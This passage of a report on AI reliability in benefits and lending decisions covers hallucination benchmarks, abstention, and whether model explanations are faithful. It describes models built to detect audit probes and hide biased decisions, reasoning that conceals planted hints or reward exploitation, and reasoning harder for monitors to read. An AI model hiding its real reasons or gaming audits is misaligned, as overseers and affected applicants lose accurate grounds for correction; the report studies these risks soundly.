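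The person who decides on release should set the passing mark before seeing the results. Suppose officials working alone get 1% of claims wrong, or 100 a month. The new system is better if it leaves 68 errors and worse if it leaves 127, so the decision depends on whether the checks fail together. Real offices may already do much worse than 1%. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of American food stamp refusals are incorrect.

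### When the supplier changes the model

The contract should fix the model's version and require notice of any change. Because Simpson and colleagues saw results shift while the model's name stayed the same, the office also runs 200 old files with known answers through the model every night. If an unusual number of answers change, the office treats this as an unannounced change to the model.

The team has to repeat the tests on a new version and compare its results with the old one's, claim by claim. Suppose the new version misreads 400 claims a month instead of 500. It might have corrected 200 old errors and introduced 100 new ones, all on payslips from one employer. There are fewer errors overall, but people who had no trouble before now face wrongful refusals. If the new version passes, it handles a tenth of the claims for a month before it takes over. The code for the rules hasn't changed,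 so the team doesn't have to test it again.

### HALO

FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, has published a similar design called HALO (Hallucination-Aware Layered Oversight). *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes its six layers. The model answers from approved documents and follows a fixed sequence of steps, with limits on what it can do. Rules and a second language model check its output, and the system declines to answer when support is weak. The system logs every step, and monitoring software looks for falling quality and tests possible repairs.

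HALO scores each extracted value out of 1. An exact match in the document counts for 0.30, a position near the right label for 0.40, a valid format for 0.15 and a plausible size for 0.15. Lind's €2,480 would get 0.60 if the program judged it too far from the words "Gross pay", and 1.00 otherwise. The label check improves on a plain quotation check, but it depends on the page layout.

The paper's main example is a hypothetical insurer whose system improves from 72% to 88% correct, still below the paper's 90% target. The actual test covers only the rule-based check and the second model, using 2,700 answers that people had already marked for hallucinations. The rule-based check had an AUROC of 0.640. The second model did much better, at about 0.845, and averaging the two scores was slightly worse than using the second model alone. Withholding the half of the answers that the rule-based check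 scored worst reduced the share of released answers with hallucinations from 35% to 24%.

Răduță and colleagues conclude that with HALO "a hallucination cannot reach the user unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". Their results contradict this for the layers they tested, and nobody has tested all six together. They also describe the overall miss rate as the product of the layers' miss rates, which holds only if the layers fail independently. To their credit, they report the disappointing average and list most of these limits.

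### The composite abstention architecture

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking with a separate gate. The gate collects three numbers between 0 and 1: A, how far three answers to the same question agree; P, how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded; and C, the share of the answer's main words that appear in the source. It then calculates

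S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. The system abstains if either the model or the gate says no.

Hintsanen tested this on 50 handmade questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all old models now. The combined system was right 96% to 98% of the time, counting correct abstentions, and hallucinated on at most 4% of questions. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the instruction alone gave the same 98% accuracy and no hallucinations. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate improved the result by one question in 50. Hintsanen still concludes that near-zero hallucination required both parts.

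The gate made a bigger difference in a second test, which had 100 questions and no source text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions with only the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. But abstaining was always right in this test, so a program that never answers would also have scored 100%. Hintsanen presents the work as a proof of concept and says that the gate adds no value if larger tests show no gain over the instruction.

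The gate alone is weak against errors like Lind's. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently answered from one of them, and the gate let 70% of these answers through. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for them (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give an S of 0.54, just under the limit. A model that reads the wrong column every time would score far lower and pass easily. The combined system also needs 22 model calls per question, or 1.1 million a month to check five facts in each of 10,000 claims. HALO's label check would suit this office better.

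### Work that cannot be divided

The office's design works because a payslip shows the pay and a rule determines what follows from it. Many questions in the same building can't be answered that way. For example, Lind might ask whether she should accept extra shifts that would raise her pay to €1,640. Code can calculate that she would earn €400 more before tax and lose the €180 supplement, but whether the shifts are worth it depends on her health, her childcare and how long the bakery will keep offering them.

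Some decisions depend on a judgment that isn't in the file. In many unemployment schemes, people who quit can claim only if they had a good reason. Magesh and colleagues describe how a claimant may mention worries about staffing and safety in passing, and the official has to find out whether those worries meet the legal test. A model can copy out what the claimant said, but it can't extract whether the reason was good enough. It can draft questions for the official to ask, as in Colorado, but the official has to judge the answers.

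Automatic checks are also weaker on free text, where HALO's rule-based check had an AUROC of about 0.57, not far above chance. Răduță and colleagues accept that tasks without a checkable source have to rely on the second model and on abstention. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested chatbots on questions about American food and health benefits and found mixed results, with a risk that the chatbots would give wrong information in a confident tone.

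An office that offers a chatbot for questions about benefits should limit it to finding and quoting the published rules, and have a person handle requests for advice. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and then there is no refusal for an official to check or for her to appeal.

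## Can current models tell what they do not know?

A benefits chatbot does far less harm if it declines the questions it would get wrong. Kalai and colleagues expect models to do this once they lose points for wrong answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can distinguish well enough between facts they have stored and facts they haven't. Test results from the past year give each side some support.

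### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test consists of short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The model has to answer from memory, without a search tool or documents. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong (Jackson, Keating et al., *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

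One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly right, 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. A second model does the grading, and two formulas turn the grades into scores:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

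The net score is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is easier to misread because it leaves out right answers. A rate of 70% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time, not that 70% of all its answers were wrong.

Two models with very different hallucination rates can give almost the same number of wrong answers, because the rate applies only to the questions a model did not get right. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, got 67.2% of the original questions right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the other 32.8%. That makes about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, got 16% right and had a rate of 26% on the other 84%, which makes about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

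Even specialists can misdefine the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article then reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of its total answers.

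The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then learns the answers to five of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 22/27, or 81%, although it makes no new errors.

### How the net score can hide large differences

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with version 1.1. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so Fable must have answered 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Fable's net score is the third highest and Argon isn't in the top three, so Argon scored at most 46. With a score of 46, Argon would have answered about 48% right and 2% wrong. The table uses these figures to compare it with Fable.

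| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon, if its net score is 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Partly right or no answer | 10 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 24% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 46 |

Fable gives 20 more right answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones. The net score weights right and wrong answers equally, so the two models tie. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Argon would lead by 42 to 2, and with no penalty, Fable would lead by 68 to 48.

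For a decision system, Argon's pattern is usually better. Suppose an office passes every unanswered question to an official, who answers each one correctly in 20 minutes. On the table's figures, choosing Argon over Fable gives officials 40 more questions and prevents 20 errors, so preventing each error takes 40 minutes of work. If Argon got only 30 questions in 100 right, it would take about an hour. The harm a wrongful refusal does to an applicant far outweighs an hour of an official's time. The office would also have trouble finding Fable's 22 errors, since they are mixed in with 68 right answers.

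Fable's pattern is better when errors do little harm or someone checks every answer anyway. An official who wants to know which regulation probably covers a case, and who will then read it, gains more from 68 good leads than from 48.

Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, had the highest score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it is a better choice than Fable for almost any office. It is also a better choice than Argon unless one error outweighs at least four right answers.

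### How the scores changed in a year

The new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and switched to a different grading model. Most models score lower as a result.

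Progress is therefore easier to judge on the original questions. When the test came out in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead shortly afterwards with 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Before the questions changed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 44, and Fable 5.1 had 43.

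Anthropic's gain came almost entirely from knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 questions in 100 right and about 31 wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 67 right and 24 wrong, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. This fits what Yona and colleagues describe, since the newer model has stored far more facts but is no better at declining questions it cannot answer correctly. On a smaller scale, Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5 and about two more wrong ones, so the net score stayed the same.

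Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 54 of the old questions right and 40 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 of the new ones right and only 5 wrong. The new questions are harder and should have produced more wrong answers, so they can't explain the drop in errors. Carbon abstains on questions that Gemini 3 Pro would have guessed at, so a frontier model can be cautious and still know a lot. This is consistent with what Kalai and colleagues hoped for, but we can't tell from the scores whether a change in rewards caused it.

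### Better self-knowledge or a higher threshold?

A model can make few errors because it is good at recognising the questions it would get wrong, or because it declines anything it isn't almost certain of. A low hallucination rate alone is no evidence that a model can recognise those questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that has about a billion weights and knows little, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%.

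To separate the two explanations, a tester would make each model answer every question and give a confidence score with each answer. The AUROC of those scores doesn't depend on the model's usual threshold for answering. The scoreboard shows how many answers each model got right and wrong at the threshold it used, but not the AUROC.

Still, Carbon's figures rule out the possibility that it skips questions at random. It was right on 59 of the roughly 64 questions it answered fully. If it had picked those 64 at random, it would know the answers to more than 90% of the whole set, but the highest accuracy on the scoreboard is 68%. If Carbon could have reached 68% by answering everything, its choice between answering and abstaining would have an AUROC of about 0.86, and a higher one if it knows less. This is slightly better than most of the values Yona and colleagues collected for older models,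 so Carbon is probably good at telling what it does not know, as well as cautious.

Fable is harder to judge because it answers nearly everything. An office with access to a confidence score could rank Fable's 90 answers and keep the 64 with the highest scores. If only 5 of those were wrong, the office could make Fable as safe as Carbon by raising the confidence threshold. If the ranking were no better than chance, about 16 of the 64 would be wrong.

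### Questions about things that do not exist

Applicants sometimes ask about a form or an allowance that doesn't exist, and the right response is to tell them so. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) used more than 60,000 invented terms and names to test whether models do this. Software spliced together pieces of real terms and names, then discarded any result that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and the legal terms include "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius".

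Any reply other than an abstention counts as a hallucination. This rule is slightly harsh, since a phrase can be missing from the collection and still make sense. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, but levamisole is a real drug, and drugs can cause dermatitis.

The wording of the question mattered a lot. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Individual models averaged from 7.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73.3% (Gemma 3 12B). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the 21 models, hallucinated on 3% of invented terms when asked if they existed and on 35% when asked what they meant. For invented names of events and works, its rate was about 29% with either question. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind today's models, so these rates may not apply to Argon or Fable.

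Specialist training did not reliably reduce hallucination. SaulLM, a model adapted for law, hallucinated on 90% of the invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from. A medical version of Gemma had a hallucination rate of 47%, compared with 90% for the original, but a medical version of Mistral did worse than the original Mistral.

The models that abstained most on invented terms, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Some of their good results may come from a low threshold for declining questions of every kind.

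Few people will ask about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, so testing models on them is mainly useful if it predicts how models handle obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare real concepts, but at only 0.32 with those for common ones.

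Even when a model declines to answer, its reply can contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false or invented claims about something related in 11 of them. A web search often keeps a model from treating an invented term as real, because the search finds nothing. An office can do the same more cheaply by having ordinary code look up a form's name in the office's own list before the model answers.

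### Inside the choice between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. The study used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the test questions had no definite answer. Others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents removed.

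Nguyen and colleagues look at the model's scores for its first token. They take the best score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtract the best score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure":

margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

If the margin is zero or more, the model is about to answer. This test matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases.

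The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions to decline. Yet they were about to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-weight Qwen to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced the margin to a small group of internal components, typically about 5% of the total. Components that push towards answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the result. The paper concludes that this kind of hallucination is a failure of control, not knowledge. This is a little overstated, because an AUROC of 0.81 also means the information was often wrong or missing.

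In one experiment, researchers amplified the components that favour abstaining by up to three times. The models answered fewer unanswerable questions (20% instead of 30%), but they also declined more answerable ones (42% instead of 32%). This is the effect of a higher threshold for answering, rather than better self-knowledge.

In the other experiment, a small separate network read the components one by one and made the decision itself, which made better use of the models' own information. It decided correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves, and wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the models. It also beat the models by about 7 points on average on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on. This result is some evidence against Yona and colleagues' doubt that probes carry over to new kinds of questions.

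The study has two limits that matter to a buyer. It covers questions that nobody could answer from the material given, whereas most errors on AA-Omniscience are on questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which customers of Anthropic and Google don't have.

### Summarising a supplied document

Much office work doesn't depend on a model's memory, because the facts are in the documents it is given. Vectara, a software company, keeps a public leaderboard for this kind of task. Each model summarises documents, and a program checks the summaries for statements the documents don't support. The ranking differs from that of AA-Omniscience.

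There are good reasons to expect models to perform differently when recalling facts and when summarising a document. A model that has stored few facts can still summarise a lease accurately, since it only has to keep to the text. A model that has stored many may add something it learned elsewhere, such as that the building is subject to rent control. A fact like that would earn a point on AA-Omniscience, but in a summary it counts as a hallucination even if it's true, because an official can't find it in the lease. Abstaining is also less useful in a summary, since the information is usually in the document and the office needs it.

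Artificial Analysis runs a stricter test of document work with 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. A memo gets no credit if it contains a serious statement that the source documents don't support, even if it meets every requirement. This test is more relevant to a firm like Steven Schwartz's than a quiz about coal coke.

### What a buyer can infer

An office that wants a chatbot to answer questions from memory has good reason to prefer Carbon to Fable, and may prefer Argon if errors would be very harmful. But if the office can supply the rules as text, it should do that instead, and these scores then become much weaker evidence for choosing a model. They are hardly evidence at all for the payslip reader in the invented benefits office, because Marta Lind's €2,480 was on the page, and a model that copies it from the wrong column may show no uncertainty.

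Overall rankings also hide differences between subjects. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Scores go out of date quickly. By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which led the overall ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. A buyer can't assume that it abstains as often as Fable 5.1 did.

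The scores are good enough to draw up a shortlist. To choose from it, the office could put 300 questions from its own past files to each model, with the instructions and documents it would use in practice. It should remove the page that holds the answer from some of the files, so that abstaining is the right response. It should then count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and weigh them by their consequences for the office and its applicants. If a model gets 6 of the 300 wrong, its true error rate on such questions is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. That is precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 22%, but not from one of 4%.

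## Do a model's explanations show how it decided?

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the bank tells her that her debts are too high. Her debts are high, so she spends a year paying them off, applies again and is refused again. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model did. The bank's explanation is unfaithful, even though it describes her finances correctly. It also misleads the bank's reviewers, who will check the debt figures and not the postcode.

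### Dividing a score among the inputs

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for explaining a single score. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP in 2017. The software feeds the model altered versions of the applicant's data and records how the score changes, so neither method requires knowledge of the model's workings.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying and gives one applicant, Nadia Berg, 20%. SHAP starts with the average applicant's figures and replaces them with Berg's one at a time.

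| Berg's figures in use | Model's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Income only | 60% |
| Debts only | 50% |
| Income and debts | 20% |

If her income is added first, it lowers her score by 10 points, and her debts then lower it by 40. If her debts are added first, they lower it by 20 points, and her income then lowers it by 30. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets −20 and debts get −30, which add up to the full 50-point gap. Ten inputs can be added in 3.6 million orders, so the software usually has to approximate the average. An exact shortcut exists for models built from decision trees, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

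LIME measures how the score changes close to the applicant. The software invents a few thousand people who resemble Berg, gets the model's score f for each, and looks for a simple weighted sum g that imitates those scores. It chooses the g with the lowest value of

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an invented person, π(x′) gives more weight to people more like Berg, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs. The result might be that each extra €100 of monthly income adds two points.

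The two methods can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose the model refuses everyone who owes more than €10,000, and Berg owes €30,000. SHAP attributes the refusal to her debts. But if the invented people LIME tests all owe between €25,000 and €35,000, the model refuses them all, and LIME gives the debts no weight. Berg needs SHAP's answer, but it doesn't tell her that she has to pay off €20,000.

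The same method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. LIME draws its invented people at random, so its explanation can change from one run to the next. *TRACE* (2026) considers this a structural weakness that no patch will fix. SHAP's explanation can depend on which program computes it. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) applied two SHAP programs to the same neural network on 200 cases. The two programs' rankings of the inputs had a correlation of only 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order.

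### A biased model with innocent explanations

A dishonest developer can exploit the invented people because many of them are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a program to tell real records from altered copies and built it into a model. The model decided by race alone if the program classed a record as real, and otherwise used a meaningless input that the researchers had made up. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected the test and reduced emissions until it ended.

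On the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute, LIME ranked the meaningless input first for every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still failed to rank race first in 84% of cases. Slack and colleagues also built a model that judged German loan applicants by sex alone. The trick worked on 91% of LIME's explanations and 85% of SHAP's. To fool SHAP, the disguised model had to be less biased. It made the same decision as the openly biased model in 91% of the Broward County cases and 80% of the German ones.

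The attack is seven years old. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but *TRACE* still treats the attack as a real risk for regulators, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still lists SHAP as open to manipulation.

An auditor could have caught this model without explanation software. It rated every black defendant as high risk and nobody else, which a table of results by race would have shown. Such a table is less conclusive when the bias is subtle, because groups can also differ for legitimate reasons. The attack also takes deliberate effort, so it poses little risk to an office examining a model it built itself, but more to a regulator examining a lender's model.

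*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into sentences for staff. This adds a second step at which the explanation can become false. Given a value of −30 for debts, a language model might write that Berg's debts "have grown recently", although the figures contain nothing about growth. It would be safer to have ordinary code fill in a fixed template, though the text would be duller.

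### Planted hints

A language model's chain of thought seems more promising as an explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and each new token depends on the text so far. But the answer also depends directly on the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the reasoning and one that bypasses it. Because of the second route, a fact in the question can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

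In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When Anthropic's researchers used rewards that led models to exploit such hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

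Models trained to reason before answering do much better than older chatbots. In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Young extended the experiment to 12 open models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a model might read that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, that it had chosen C itself in an earlier conversation, or that a stolen answer key listed C. In 10,276 runs a model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table includes six of the 12 models.

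| Model | Test | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 40% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears three times, with very different rates. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that his judge was more generous, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The choice of judge greatly affects the results. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, raised the average over all 12 models from 70% to 83% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first, with 99%. These tests show that reasoning models often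 leave out what influenced them, but the percentages aren't reliable enough for a buyer to use them to choose between two models.

Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 36% of the time when it was their own supposed earlier answer. The lower figure is more worrying for an office, because its files are full of earlier decisions. If a file notes that a colleague refused the same applicant last year, a model might follow that note and then justify the decision entirely by this year's payslips.

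A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. The phrase search found mentions of the professor in nearly all the reasoning that followed his hint, but the judge found that the answer depended on him in only 54% of cases.

### From the reasoning to the letter

Applicants usually see a model's answer but not its reasoning. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint.

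| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time and in none of its 819 answers. The word search is crude, since "source" or "evaluation" can appear in a long text for other reasons. Still, an office that stores only the final answer would lose most of the evidence that something improper had influenced that answer. Reviewers need the reasoning as well, though a factor it doesn't mention may still have influenced the answer.

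*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues fluently for it both times.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research in which a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model that has to combine ten rules can't easily do so without writing down intermediate results. On easier questions, it may settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that no longer affects the answer. This kind of explanation is therefore less reliable for simple benefit claims. A model can compare €1,240 with a limit of €1,600 without writing anything down, so its written explanation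 of the comparison may have had no effect on the result.

### GPT-6 Astra

Chains of thought don't necessarily become easier to monitor as models improve. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The finding is therefore weak evidence that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary office work. But an office that relies on reading a model's reasoning now has to check whether that reasoning is still informative in every new version. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

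Fortune (2026) reported that some outside researchers were concerned about Astra's "looped" design, in which the model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would take the technique further, until models reason in steps that no human can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

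### Looking inside the network

The most direct way to learn how a model reached an answer is to examine its calculation. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, but individual numbers mean little. Researchers train a second network to rewrite the list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. Then they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output, and draw these effects as a map. To test the map, they switch a feature on or off and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

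Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to explain one kind of hallucination. It found features, active by default, that lead the model to say it can't answer. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default ones. This usually works well: the model named Michael Jordan's sport and declined to name one for Michael Batkin, who doesn't exist. But a name can activate the "known entity" features even when the model hasn't stored the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. The researchers estimated that their maps gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

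In July 2026 Anthropic published a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so the pattern reflects a general readiness to say the word. They can then compare the model's activity at any moment with these patterns to get a ranked list of words.

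The lists can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2, the list contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the list before the model started its reply. The patterns behind these words also affect the model's answers. After the model had settled on soccer as its example of a sport, the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, and it answered "Rugby".

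This readable part never makes up more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but a small share of activity can have a large effect on behaviour. In one test, swapping the readable part of a concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, about 93% of the concept's variation, did so in 5%. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much of a model's overall behaviour these methods explain.

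Information can also affect an answer without appearing on the list. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared on the list only when they asked the model to name the part of speech. Similarly, an auditor who searched a benefits model's list for "foreign" and didn't find it could not conclude that nationality had no effect on the decision.

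A positive finding is more useful. The researchers examined a model that others had secretly trained to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on the model's lists even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared on those of a comparison model. But the researchers already knew about the hidden aim, which made it easier to choose which words to look for.

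The same paper gives another reason to distrust justifications that a model writes afterwards. The researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 start its answer with an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" showed up strongly in the internal readings, yet the model argued for the forced option in 88% of cases.

There seems to be no published case of an office or court using such a reading to justify a decision about a person. Producing one requires specialists and access to the model's internal numbers.

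### Explanations and wrong advice

An official who receives a faithful explanation still has to notice when the advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people more accurate overall, but did so by making them more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

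When most advice is right, people can make more accurate decisions by accepting more of it, even if they also accept more of the wrong advice. Suppose 75 of 100 pieces of advice are right, and explanations raise the share of these that people accept from 80% to 88%, which adds six correct decisions. If explanations also raise acceptance of the 25 wrong pieces from 60% to 64%, that adds only one mistake. A manager would see better results, but the people affected by the model's errors would be slightly worse off.

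Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate estimates based on the car's photos and its specifications. People followed the advice more often when the two estimates agreed, even though the researchers had designed the test so that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Disagreement barely changed people's decisions. In the invented benefits office, a green tick for "form and payslip agree" would probably make the official less careful when Marta Lind and the model report the same wrong pay.

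Earlier evidence is mixed. According to Mishra and colleagues, a meta-analysis found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further. In one experiment they cite, showing which inputs mattered most led people to accept more right advice but no more wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes a study in which causal explanations helped people notice that the AI was wrong, while misleading pictures and text together made matters worse. Long written explanations look riskier because, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe them if they sound plausible, without checking the logic.

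Whether people can verify a claim independently seems to predict their reliance better than whether they are given an explanation. They can check a claim against a highlighted line on a payslip, but not against a paragraph about why the model is confident. Making people think before they see the advice also reduces overreliance, though it takes more effort. The invented office does this by having the official type in Lind's pay before it shows the model's figure.

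### Debugging, audit and reasons owed to a person

All these methods are good enough for debugging, because a developer can test what they suggest and loses only an afternoon if it is wrong. For example, if SHAP suggests that a chest X-ray model relies on the word "portable", she can remove the word and see whether the predictions change.

An audit requires stronger evidence, because the company being audited may want to pass. An auditor can use attributions, stored reasoning and internal readings to find problems, but shouldn't clear a model because these show none. She also needs results that don't depend on the model's explanations, such as outcomes by group, or the decisions it makes when the same files are run again with only the nationality changed.

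A person who wants to contest a refusal needs the reason that applied in her own case. LIME is a poor source for that reason if another run might give a different one. Exact SHAP values for a tree model are better, if the bank says whom it compared her with. An explanation that gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision is easier to use and verify, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that such explanations also give the most help to people who want to game the model. A chain of thought can't establish the reason by itself, since it may omit the deciding factor.

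The invented benefits office avoids much of this difficulty because ordinary code applies its rules, so a refusal letter can state the rule that produced the refusal.

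## Do checks around a model catch its errors?

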